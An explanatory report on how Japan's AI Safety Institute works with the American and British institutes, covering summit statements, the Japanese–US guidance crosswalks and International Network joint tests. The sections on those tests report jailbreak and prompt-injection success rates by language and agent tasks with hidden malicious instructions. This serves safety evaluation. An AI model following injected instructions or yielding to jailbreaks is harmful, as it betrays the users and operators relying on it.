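# The Japan AI Safety Institute's ties with its American and British counterparts

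## What are the three institutes, and what did Japan and the United States promise in April 2024?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a small government body in Tokyo that studies how to judge whether artificial intelligence is safe and writes guidance for the organisations that build and use it. Japan set it up in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States announced similar institutes, and ministers expected it to work with both from the start.

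### Three institutes with different jobs

The idea took hold around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, where Britain brought governments together to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI models. Britain founded its own AI Safety Institute that month and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute (UK AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does research and tests "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, before companies release them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that no law obliges a company to hand over a model, which leaves the institute dependent on developers' goodwill. Most of those developers are American, so the US government's attitude also matters.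 According to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its early access after reports that the White House had restricted it.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, dates the American institute to November 2023 in one line and to February 2024 in the table below it. The US government announced the institute in November and appointed its leadership in February, which probably explains the discrepancy. CAISI writes technical standards for evaluating models and tests models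 itself under agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST (2026), its memoranda of understanding can provide access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of test results, and a waiver of the usual terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for a Japanese institute in December 2023, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) launched on 14 February 2024. Ten ministries and agencies and five public bodies founded it jointly, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The ten included the Cabinet Office, the economy, foreign and defence ministries, and the National Police Agency. Four of the five public bodies are research institutes: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology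 (AIST) and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. The fifth is the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which houses J-AISI's secretariat. The health, agriculture and transport ministries have joined since. J-AISI now gives the total number of ministries and agencies as twelve rather than thirteen because it counts two offices of the Cabinet Secretariat as one.

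The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), a set of introductory slides, has a chart showing that policy is set above the institute. The ministries settle the government's line on AI safety in a liaison council run by the Cabinet Office, and J-AISI's director chairs a steering committee that decides the work programme. In the 2025 report, J-AISI's staff called the institute a "virtual organization" whose many parent bodies follow different rules on handling information and whose layers of governance make quick decisions hard. They noted that Britain had put policy and technical work together inside one ministry.

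J-AISI was expected to work with foreign institutes from the beginning. At the liaison council's first meeting on 29 February 2024, the science and technology minister, Sanae Takaichi, said J-AISI would cooperate with bodies in Britain, the United States and elsewhere as it studied standards and methods, according to the minutes published by Japan's Cabinet Office, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回） 議事要旨* (2024). J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, named the same two countries. She wanted J-AISI to learn from those further ahead and then take a lead itself. The government lists three duties for J-AISI: research and standards for safety evaluation, methods for carrying out such evaluations, and cooperation with counterparts abroad, such as the British and American institutes.

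J-AISI has mainly written guidance. Its core publications are two guides from September 2024, one on what to examine when evaluating an AI system and the other on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. In September 2025 it released a free evaluation tool with source code. The Cabinet Office judged this record more harshly than J-AISI did. In an assessment at the back of the April 2026 plan, its officials wrote that J-AISI lacked the means to build evaluation tools or run evaluations by itself, and that it had hired contractors including NEC to develop an automatic checking tool, which it then published under its own name. They concluded that J-AISI had produced only guides for companies because it lacked people and money. That is slightly overstated, since J-AISI has also taken part in joint test exercises through the International Network, a group that government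 AI institutes launched in November 2024. But it had no dedicated test facility of its own and, unlike the British and American institutes, was not examining frontier models before release.

### Thirty people, and a plan for sixty

The institutes differ greatly in size. The staff numbers below come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, published in March 2026. The targets and budgets come from the Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan.

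| | J-AISI | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 30 | about 60 | about 200 |
| Staffing target | 60, then 100 | 80 (as of 2024) | 300 |
| Budget | ¥380 million (supplementary budget, fiscal 2024) | $10 million (fiscal 2024) | £100 million (initial funding) |

The budget figures cover different periods, so they are comparable only to an order of magnitude. At the exchange rates the Cabinet Office used, the American budget is about four times the Japanese one, and the British budget is about fifty times the Japanese one. The staff numbers also need care, because J-AISI's thirty include part-timers and people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN, and the Cabinet Office's figure for CAISI, only about thirty, is based on information from 2024.

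J-AISI had already reported about thirty staff in January 2025, so it had not grown in over a year. In December 2025 the government decided to expand it. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported the decision from a draft of the AI Basic Plan, Japan's national AI strategy. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, including an immediate expansion to about twice the current number of staff. Four days earlier Takaichi, by then prime minister, had told her ministers to aim for 200 people, the British level. The Cabinet Office's timetable is more modest, with 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028.

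The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 then allocated ¥8.8 billion to J-AISI. Recruitment has been slower. From mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend staff, provisionally thirteen people, who were to arrive between April and July. One of the posts was for liaison with institutes abroad. In April 2026 officials still described J-AISI as having thirty staff and growing to sixty.

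It is unclear whether the institute has reached that size, as no later headcount has come to light. The Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 slides show a secretariat of three groups instead of the earlier six teams, but give no staff number. The government's ambitions have kept growing. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the government released a draft revision of the Basic Plan in June, only six months after the original, with more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against the misuse of AI.

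### What Kishida and Biden agreed

J-AISI was eight weeks old when Kishida made an official visit to President Joe Biden in Washington. On 10 April 2024 the two leaders issued a long joint statement on defence, space, technology, energy and much else, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *United States-Japan Joint Leaders’ Statement*. In half of one sentence, the leaders committed to "strengthening collaboration between the national AI Safety Institutes". The other half concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree international principles for advanced AI that Japan had started in 2023 as chair of the G7.

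The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), a companion document that the two governments coordinated, gives more detail in a short paragraph on AI safety. Each government planned to support the other in establishing its institute. Both institutes already existed, at least formally, so this was more encouragement than a task. The governments also committed to future collaboration, "including on interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety". Guidance is interoperable when an organisation that has followed one country's version can reuse most of that work for the other's. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it fails. Collaborating on evaluations could mean testing a model together, but it could equally mean agreeing on how each institute should do its own testing.

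The paragraph ends with the only piece of work it names, a "crosswalk" between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business (AI GfB) and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Both are voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. A crosswalk matches the terms or provisions of one framework with those of another and notes where they differ. Officials had already started this work. The fact sheet describes it as "currently underway", and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) later dated its start to January 2024, before the institute existed.

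In a separate entry on AI-generated content, both governments promised to label and authenticate their own official material where possible, and to do technical research and standards work, some of it jointly. They did not assign any of this to the institutes.

Neither passage on the institutes includes a budget or a deadline. The governments did not promise to test any model jointly, exchange staff, or share any access to models that one of them might obtain from a company. They were far more specific elsewhere in the same documents, where they agreed that a working group on ship repair would first meet by June 2024 and that two Japanese astronauts would fly to the lunar surface. The vagueness on AI safety is what one would expect for two organisations that had barely opened, and was not simply the usual style of summit documents.

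A leaders' statement of this kind is a political commitment. No parliament ratifies it, no court enforces it, and a later government can let it lapse without breaking any law. The two governments described the contents of the fact sheet as "political understandings" and plans for further cooperation. By contrast, when Biden reaffirmed the American commitment to defend Japan, the leaders cited its legal source, Article V of the two countries' security treaty. A sentence in a joint statement can still give officials on both sides a reason to spend time on a subject, and something to point to when they ask for resources.

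### An agreement between the institutes?

Agencies that want something more specific than a sentence in a summit statement, but less than a treaty, usually sign a memorandum. It is normally not binding either, but it names the parties and tends to set out what they will do. The summit papers mention several, including one on quantum computing between NIST, which houses the American AI institute, and AIST, one of J-AISI's founding bodies. RIKEN, another founder, had a new memorandum with Argonne National Laboratory on the use of AI in science. The parent organisations were therefore used to such memoranda, but the summit produced none on AI safety.

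Britain and the United States already had a memorandum of understanding on the work of their two AI institutes, signed on 1 April 2024, nine days before the Kishida-Biden statement. They announced that they intended to carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and to explore exchanges of personnel. These were only intentions, but an outsider could later check whether the test had taken place. Two years later, the Cabinet Office in Tokyo listed joint testing with the American institute among UK AISI's activities, and NIST named UK AISI among the partners with which CAISI has memoranda of understanding. NIST named no Japanese body in that group; the other partners were AI developers and the General Services Administration, which handles procurement for the US government.

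The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and its American counterpart do not appear to have signed an agreement of their own. J-AISI's account of its international cooperation up to March 2026 lists only one memorandum with a foreign partner, signed on 29 October 2025 with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It covers sharing information and good practice on evaluating models, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing where the technology is heading. J-AISI also reported exchanging views with the American and British authorities and working with them in the International Network. The closest equivalent to a bilateral agreement is the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad memorandum on science and technology that the Japanese and American governments, rather than the institutes, signed on 28 October 2025.

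J-AISI's limited means may be part of the reason. A memorandum on joint testing suits two institutes that both test models, and Japan had little to contribute to one in 2024. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, a January 2026 funding plan from Japan's economy ministry (METI), judged that J-AISI's staff and budget were still too weak for its safety and security work, citing the British and American institutes for comparison. In the spring of 2024, Japan did have a nearly finished set of guidelines, which officials on both sides were already comparing with NIST's framework.

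## What did the comparison of Japanese and American AI guidance find?

Japanese and American AI guidance covers many of the same topics in different words, and each country's guidance omits some points that the other's includes. Officials published the comparison in two parts in 2024, one on terms and one on concepts. They noted no difference on 33 of the 39 topics they compared, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

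### Two frameworks, organised differently

NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023. The framework groups the work of handling risk into four functions. Govern is for setting policies and assigning responsibility, Map for working out where people will use a system and what could go wrong, Measure for testing and tracking those risks, and Manage for deciding which to deal with first and acting on them. NIST divides each function into numbered subcategories. Measure 2.7, for example, covers evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. An online companion, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for each subcategory.

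The AI RMF also describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

According to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024), METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) merged three older guidelines, from 2017, 2019 and 2022, into the AI GfB and released it on 19 April 2024. The AI GfB centres on ten guiding principles. Each company should apply seven of them in its own work: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Companies should pursue the other three, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation, together with society. A long appendix explains how to put the principles into practice.

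The Japanese guidelines also divide duties by role. A developer builds the AI, a provider puts it into a product or service, and a business user uses it at work. MIC's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.01* (2024) gives the example of an unstaffed convenience store, where image recognition calculates what each customer owes. The firm that built the system is the developer, the franchise company is the provider, and the individual stores are the business users. On security, developers should build in protections and keep up with the latest trends, providers should also handle vulnerabilities, and business users should carry out security measures. The AI RMF arranges its advice by activity instead, so each organisation must work out which subcategories apply to it.

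Neither text is binding, but a company that works in both countries may have customers who ask about one and a head office that follows the other. A crosswalk saves it from comparing the texts itself and helps it see what it still has to add. The crosswalk also appealed to Japan because a Japanese company could in principle use NIST's AI RMF to map the AI GfB to other frameworks and standards. Slides from J-AISI (2025) show the AI RMF as a hub, because it already had crosswalks to international standards and to Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify. Each step loses some detail, though, so a match reached through two crosswalks still needs checking.

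### Crosswalk 1: the terms

The AI GfB was still a draft when officials began the comparison. J-AISI released the first part on 30 April, eleven days after the ministries finished the guidelines. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* is a six-page table that sets the AI RMF's definitions beside the Japanese ones.

Some definitions match almost word for word. The AI RMF defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The Japanese text uses "under a variety of conditions" and adds that the system should avoid seriously wrong decisions about unrelated events. Both texts define security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard properties in information security.

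Other pairs of terms differ more than they appear to. The AI RMF defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. The Japanese text defines it as the AI "works satisfactorily for the requirements", and defines reliability in nearly the same way. A system that gets one answer in ten wrong satisfies the Japanese definition if its owner asked for no better, but the American definition still requires measuring how far the answers are from the truth.

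The comparison found no Japanese definition of validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy. This matters less for privacy, which is one of the ten principles and comes with a duty to follow Japan's data protection law, and for explainability and interpretability, which have their own provision under transparency. The gap on validation is more serious. In the AI RMF, validation means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. The nearest Japanese idea is verifiability, which in practice means keeping logs so that someone can check the system's decisions later. A company could keep such logs without showing that its system is fit for its intended use.

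The drafters reported "no clear mention" of resilience in the AI GfB. In the AI RMF, a resilient system withstands unexpected events or at least fails safely. The Japanese guidelines focus on security and say that no one can remove every vulnerability. However, the safety principle in a later edition, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), says companies should decide in advance how they will respond when a system becomes unsafe.

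The American guidance has gaps too. Crosswalk 1 gives a Japanese definition of accountability, as actual and legal responsibility for AI, but leaves the American definition blank. It also lists four Japanese terms that the AI RMF does not define: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The human-centric principle has the most force, since it requires companies to respect human rights that are guaranteed by the constitution or recognised internationally. The other three are expectations, and partly industrial policy, which a risk manual has little reason to cover. An American firm could follow the whole AI RMF without documenting anything about fair competition.

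### Crosswalk 2: thirty-nine topics

The second part followed on 17 September 2024 (18 September in Japan). NIST's *Crosswalk 2* takes its topics from the AI RMF Playbook, along with the subcategories that the Playbook links to each topic. The Japanese side then identified the provisions of the AI GfB on the same topic. The last column lists similarities and differences.

For 33 topics, that column reads "No differences noted". The other six are below. Drift is the gradual decline in a system's performance as the world becomes less like the data it learned from. A pre-trained model is one that an organisation gets ready-made and builds on.

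| Topic | AI RMF | AI GfB |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Recognises the risk and suggests red teaming | Recognises the risk |
| Deployment | Regular monitoring after release | The same, plus incentives for reporting problems |
| Decommissioning | Mechanisms and responsibilities for retiring a system safely | Disclosure to stakeholders after a system or service ends |
| Diversity and interdisciplinarity | A diverse group of people, with expertise from several disciplines | A diverse group of people |
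| Drift | Recognises the risk and stresses regular monitoring to catch it | Recognises the risk |
| Pre-trained models | Monitoring for many kinds of problem, and documented controls on outside technology | More detail on security, including finding and removing deliberate corruption ("poisoning") of a model |

A Japanese company moving towards the AI RMF would mostly have to add procedures for testing, monitoring and shutting down AI systems. An American company moving towards the Japanese guidance would have less to add, mainly incentives for reporting problems, disclosure when a service ends, and more protection against poisoning attacks.

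The table's row on adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, lists three American subcategories: Govern 4.1, on a safety-first attitude among staff; Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience; and Manage 4.1, on monitoring after release. The Japanese side lists only two items, both from the appendix: "Handling of vulnerabilities", for providers, and "Implementation of security measures", for business users. It lists nothing for developers, even though the guidelines elsewhere include an instruction for developers to consider the latest trends in security.

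For example, a Japanese company that provides a customer service chatbot and has followed only the items in that row would have a process for handling vulnerabilities. To meet the AI RMF as well, it would have to look for them. It would appoint people to attack the chatbot, for instance by trying to make it reveal another customer's data. It would then record what they found, fix the problems and test again. The records would count as evidence under Measure 2.7. The crosswalk does not explain how to run such a test or how much testing is enough.

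### How much "No differences noted" proves

According to a footnote to Crosswalk 2, the phrase means that the drafters identified no major conceptual difference, and "it does not imply that no differences are present". The count of 33 out of 39 does not measure how much the two texts overlap, partly because the drafters took the topics from an American list. Fair competition and innovation therefore have no rows of their own, and their absence from the AI RMF could not show up as a difference.

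The row on "Secure and Resilient" is the hardest to accept. Crosswalk 2 notes no difference, although Crosswalk 1 had reported five months earlier that the Japanese text did not clearly mention resilience, and the ministries had not revised the AI GfB in between. One could argue that the duties are similar even though the word is missing, but Crosswalk 2 does not make that argument.

The same row appears to contain a mistake. The only provision it cites from the main part of the AI GfB is Part 2.C.8, the principle on education and literacy, but security is Part 2.C.5. This is most likely a slip, perhaps caused by a search for the word "resilience". Principle 8 in MIC and METI's version 1.1 uses that word, but it refers to the "resilience against risks" of the people who use AI, not of the system. The row also cites the correct security items from the appendix, so the comparison on security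 still has some support.

Part 2.C.5, the security principle, appears instead in the row on risky emergent behaviour, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody designed into a system, and is the only Japanese provision cited there. But it deals with a different problem, outsiders who alter or stop a system without permission, so it is weak support for finding no difference between the Japanese and American guidance on emergent behaviour.

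Other rows are too broad for the remark to mean much. The governance row covers all 19 subcategories of Govern and, on the Japanese side, cites a whole chapter of the main text and all of Appendix 2, which is about 50 pages long. The testing and evaluation row covers 21 subcategories, including Measure 2.7, and notes no difference, although the adversarial row just before it records a difference about testing.

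The crosswalk shows that the two texts raise many of the same subjects, and it helps a reader find them. It does not show that a Japanese customer or ministry would accept a company's AI RMF records in place of Japanese ones. The Japan AI Safety Institute went further in its 2024 report, writing that the crosswalk had confirmed the two countries' interoperability on AI risk management, ahead of other countries. Japan was not the first country to compare its own framework with NIST's. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page lists a comparison with Singapore's AI Verify from October 2023.

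The page lists J-AISI as the provider of both Japanese crosswalks. NIST staff check that each crosswalk describes the AI RMF accurately, but NIST warns that including a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other framework or that either text fully covers the other.

### Translation, guides and a standard method

On 4 July 2024, between the two crosswalks, J-AISI published a Japanese translation of the AI RMF and its Playbook. It had checked the text with the US government, including the Commerce and State Departments, to establish what it calls "a fixed interpretation between Japan and the US". The translation is probably more useful to many Japanese companies than the crosswalk because it gives them the whole American framework in their own language, including the terms that the AI GfB does not define, in wording that American officials have reviewed.

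J-AISI also says it built its two guides on the crosswalk. It published the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* on the same day as Crosswalk 2 and the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* a week later. J-AISI can hardly have waited for the finished crosswalk before writing the guides, though its staff would have known what the crosswalk contained. The evaluation guide covers which risks to examine, who should examine them, and when. The red teaming guide covers how to organise, plan and time an attack on one's own system, and how to act on the results. It gives the instruction that the chatbot provider was missing, but in a separate document from the AI GfB.

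J-AISI revised both guides in March 2025. It added test items for systems that handle more than one kind of data, such as images and text, and detailed red teaming procedures based on a trial with a prototype. J-AISI acknowledged in its 2025 report that turning the guides into actual tests still took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. It developed its free evaluation tool to make this easier.

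The same report, published in March 2026, contains a plan to standardise crosswalks themselves. Under the name "resource cross-walk", J-AISI wants a common procedure for comparing guides, evaluation datasets and similar material. It intended to publish a discussion paper that month, but it is unclear whether it did. It also expected an academic paper on comparing policy documents automatically. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the following month, fits that description. It uses a large language model to compare pairs of documents, with categories taken from the *Activity Map on AI Safety*, J-AISI's chart of the work that AI safety involves. In 2024 the American Playbook supplied the topics for comparison, but with a shared list of this kind, neither country's framework would have to. People would still have to judge whether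 two provisions on the same topic require the same thing.

### An ageing comparison

The crosswalk compares the AI RMF with version 1.0 of the AI GfB, which Japan has since revised three times. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates version 1.01 to November 2024 and version 1.1 to March 2025. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) lists the same ten principles in the same order as version 1.0, so the crosswalk's references to them are still correct, except for the misplaced one on security.

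Some of the comments in Crosswalk 1 are now less accurate. Crosswalk 1 says that the AI GfB had no categories of bias, but a footnote in MIC and METI's version 1.1 describes NIST's three: systemic, statistical and computational, and human. Another footnote explains that the AI RMF distinguishes between transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how it reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision). The ministries describe these distinctions but don't adopt them, and still use "transparency" for all disclosure of information.

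In June 2026 NIST still listed only the 2024 versions of the Japanese crosswalks. By contrast, an American standards committee revised its comparison of the AI RMF with an international standard on AI risk in August 2025. Singapore has also matched AI Verify with NIST's separate profile for generative AI. The listing includes no Japanese crosswalk to that profile, although NIST published the profile two months before Crosswalk 2.

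The American text may also change soon. In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI RMF. It is unclear whether NIST has done so, and no revised edition has been found.

The row on diversity and interdisciplinarity is the most exposed to a deletion by NIST, because it relies on Govern 3.1, which belongs to a part of the framework that explicitly names diversity, equity and inclusion. The AI RMF currently goes further than the AI GfB on this topic, and a deletion could reverse that. The row on environmental impact is less certain to be affected, because Measure 2.12 concerns the environment in general and NIST could leave it alone. If NIST cut it, that row's entry, "No differences noted", would also become wrong, since the Japanese guidelines call for companies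 to examine the effect of their AI systems on the global environment. Misinformation has no row of its own, but the Japanese side of Crosswalk 1 lists measures against disinformation under both safety and fairness.

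## What has Japan's institute done with the British one?

J-AISI and UK AISI appear to have exchanged views regularly and have taken part in the same international tests, but they have published nothing comparable to J-AISI's crosswalk with NIST. There is no known paper by the two institutes alone, and no known exchange of staff. They did most of their technical work together through the International Network, where Japan worked more closely with Singapore than with Britain.

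### Meetings, mostly without details

Britain co-hosted the second AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024, when the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) was three months old. J-AISI wrote in its report for that year that it had attended a forum held alongside the summit, where institutes met bilaterally to discuss future cooperation. It did not name its partners in those meetings, but UK AISI is a reasonable guess because Britain was a co-host.

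The same report lists Britain among eleven foreign partners with which J-AISI had discussions. J-AISI counted 14 international activities, including lectures and training courses, so Britain can hardly have accounted for more than a few. The report for 2025 lists Britain again but gives no dates or subjects. Both lists name Britain rather than UK AISI, although UK AISI is the obvious partner for talks on AI safety.

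J-AISI's contacts with other British bodies are better documented. During visits to Europe, its standards staff spoke with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and with British representatives on the international standards committee for AI. They discussed standards and certification, including schemes that would certify an AI product together with the organisation behind it. J-AISI reported these talks separately from its cooperation with other safety institutes, and UK AISI had no stated part in them.

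### The International Network and its first tests

The International Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They divided the work into three tracks covering the risks of AI-generated content, joint testing of models, and risk assessment. Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on evaluating models in several languages, and that partnership led to most of Japan's later work in the Network.

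The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, a pilot for the launch, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much larger test, which took place in the months before February 2025. The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people then checked its judgments.

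The summary of the exercise credits Singapore with leading it, but the Japanese chapter says Japan and Singapore led the multilingual work together. The division of labour fits the summary better. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its Moonshot platform, wrote the guide for the human checkers and led the analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), an outside study of African participation in such projects, also treats Singapore as the leader. It found that Kenya worked only on results from Singapore's platform and had no recorded access to the models. Japan had more independence than Kenya. It supplied translations of AnswerCarefully, a Japanese set of safety questions, and was one of two countries besides Singapore to run models itself. UK AISI took part, but the description of the method lists no separate task for it.

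On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, and did badly against it in Japanese. When J-AISI tried to override the models' instructions by inserting text into the prompt, it succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English with one model, and 33% in Japanese and 23% in English with the other.

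The automated judge also did worse in Japanese than in any other language, where its verdicts differed from people's on 18.9% of answers. On one set of Japanese prompts, J-AISI's annotators rejected 81 of the first model's 400 answers, and the judge rejected only 41 of those 81. For the second model, it rejected 11 of the 30 answers that the annotators did. J-AISI still thought the judge promising as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people accepted. This is generous, since screening is meant to catch harmful answers and the judge missed about half or more of them. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made their own more similar. J-AISI recommended hiding the verdicts in future.

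### Britain turns to security

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after a meeting of the Network in Paris. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This was a smaller change than the new name suggests, because the institute had already tested public models for cyber, chemical and biological risks in April 2024.

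The change moved UK AISI's stated focus away from that of J-AISI, whose definition of AI safety still includes fairness, privacy and transparency. It had no obvious effect on their dealings. J-AISI listed exchanges with Britain both before and after the change, and UK AISI stayed in the Network and led part of its next test. But the two institutes had done so little bilateral work before February 2025 that any decline would be hard to detect. Japan has since moved in the same direction as Britain. J-AISI's plans of March 2026 include evaluating the misuse of frontier models and collecting information on AI incidents as a response to cyberattacks.

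### Testing agents

The third exercise, which the Network reported in July 2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cybersecurity.

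In Singapore's strand, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. A model passed a task if it refused a malicious request or handled a harmless one safely. Average pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Both were well below the rates for ordinary conversation in the second exercise, although that exercise used different models and tasks.

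Japan translated the tasks and tools and annotated the Japanese results. Japan, Australia and South Korea also checked Singapore's annotations in English. This time the organisers kept the automated verdicts off the main annotation sheet, as J-AISI had suggested. The table shows the pass rates according to J-AISI's human annotators.

| Type of task | Model A, English | Model A, Japanese | Model B, English | Model B, Japanese |
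|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 49% | 44% | 33% | 27% |
| Harmless request, with a malicious instruction hidden in the material | 66% | 58% | 8% | 13% |
| Harmless request that is vague or risky | 68% | 72% | 28% | 35% |

Both models were somewhat worse at refusing malicious requests in Japanese. On the other measures, they sometimes did better in Japanese and sometimes worse, but these differences are based on few tasks. The last row covers only 25 tasks per model, so the gap between 68% and 72% is a single task. The automated judge was unreliable here too, and was sometimes too strict rather than too lenient. On leaks caused by hidden instructions in Japanese, people passed Model A on 76% of tasks, while the judge passed it on 28%.

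The cybersecurity strand used two other models and 119 "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system or solve a security puzzle to find hidden text. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia varied the settings one at a time and found that most made little difference to the results. Doubling the text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, added almost no successes. Faults in the tests mattered more. On one of the two sets of tasks, a keyword search found signs of a faulty environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Evaluators who did not read the transcripts could have mistaken such failures for a lack of skill.

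UK AISI contributed its statistical method, HiBayES, and its testing software, Inspect. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis, but J-AISI is not named among the institutes that ran or analysed these tests. Japan therefore seems to have been absent from the strand that Britain led. J-AISI's lack of its own test facility may explain why it did not run the models, but it does not explain J-AISI's apparent absence from the analysis, to which Kenya's institute contributed.

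### A new name and common guidance

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". According to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator. Japan's reported contribution at this stage was to present its evaluation tools.

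The members first agreed on principles. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of consensus and five open questions. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should set clear objectives, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. They also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, the area where Japan had done most of its work. They had not settled how much to publish when a result could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

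The Network completed its first best-practice guide in July, in time for a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the Network's new acronym, NAAIMES, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It covers the process from choosing a test to finding faults in the results. For example, it advises evaluators to compare a sample of automated grades with human judgements, and J-AISI's Japanese results support this advice.

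The guide does not say who wrote which part, but its sources suggest whose work shaped it. It builds mainly on draft guidance from NIST, and it gives Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of testing software. Its bibliography of 27 items includes several by UK AISI and none by J-AISI. This is partly because the guide leaves out red teaming, the subject of one of J-AISI's two main guides. Japan may also have commented on drafts. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents three companion papers on questions left open in February, but they are by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, not J-AISI. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

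### The Frontier Technology Partnership

The two governments made their first published commitment specifically about the institutes on 14 June 2026, when Takaichi visited London. According to the Japanese prime minister's office's account of the visit, *英国訪問（２）* (首相官邸, 2026), she presented the new partnership to business leaders as a way for the two countries to lead this century's revolution in advanced technology. AI safety is a small part of it, since *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also covers quantum computing, space, telecoms, defence technology and nuclear decommissioning, and its paragraph on AI also covers chips and scientific research.

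In the one sentence about the institutes, the governments say they will "deepen cooperation between Japan AISI and UK AISI" on the science of evaluation, through the International Network. They also agreed to set up a high-level dialogue on AI, and Britain will support Japan's efforts to host an AI summit after Switzerland hosts one in 2027.

The sentence is more specific than the one Kishida and Biden agreed on in 2024, because it names a subject and a channel. But both institutes already belonged to the Network and worked on evaluation there. The text on AI sets no date for a joint test and includes no commitment to exchange staff or give access to models. The high-level dialogue is the main addition, because it would give the two governments a regular occasion to ask what the institutes had done.

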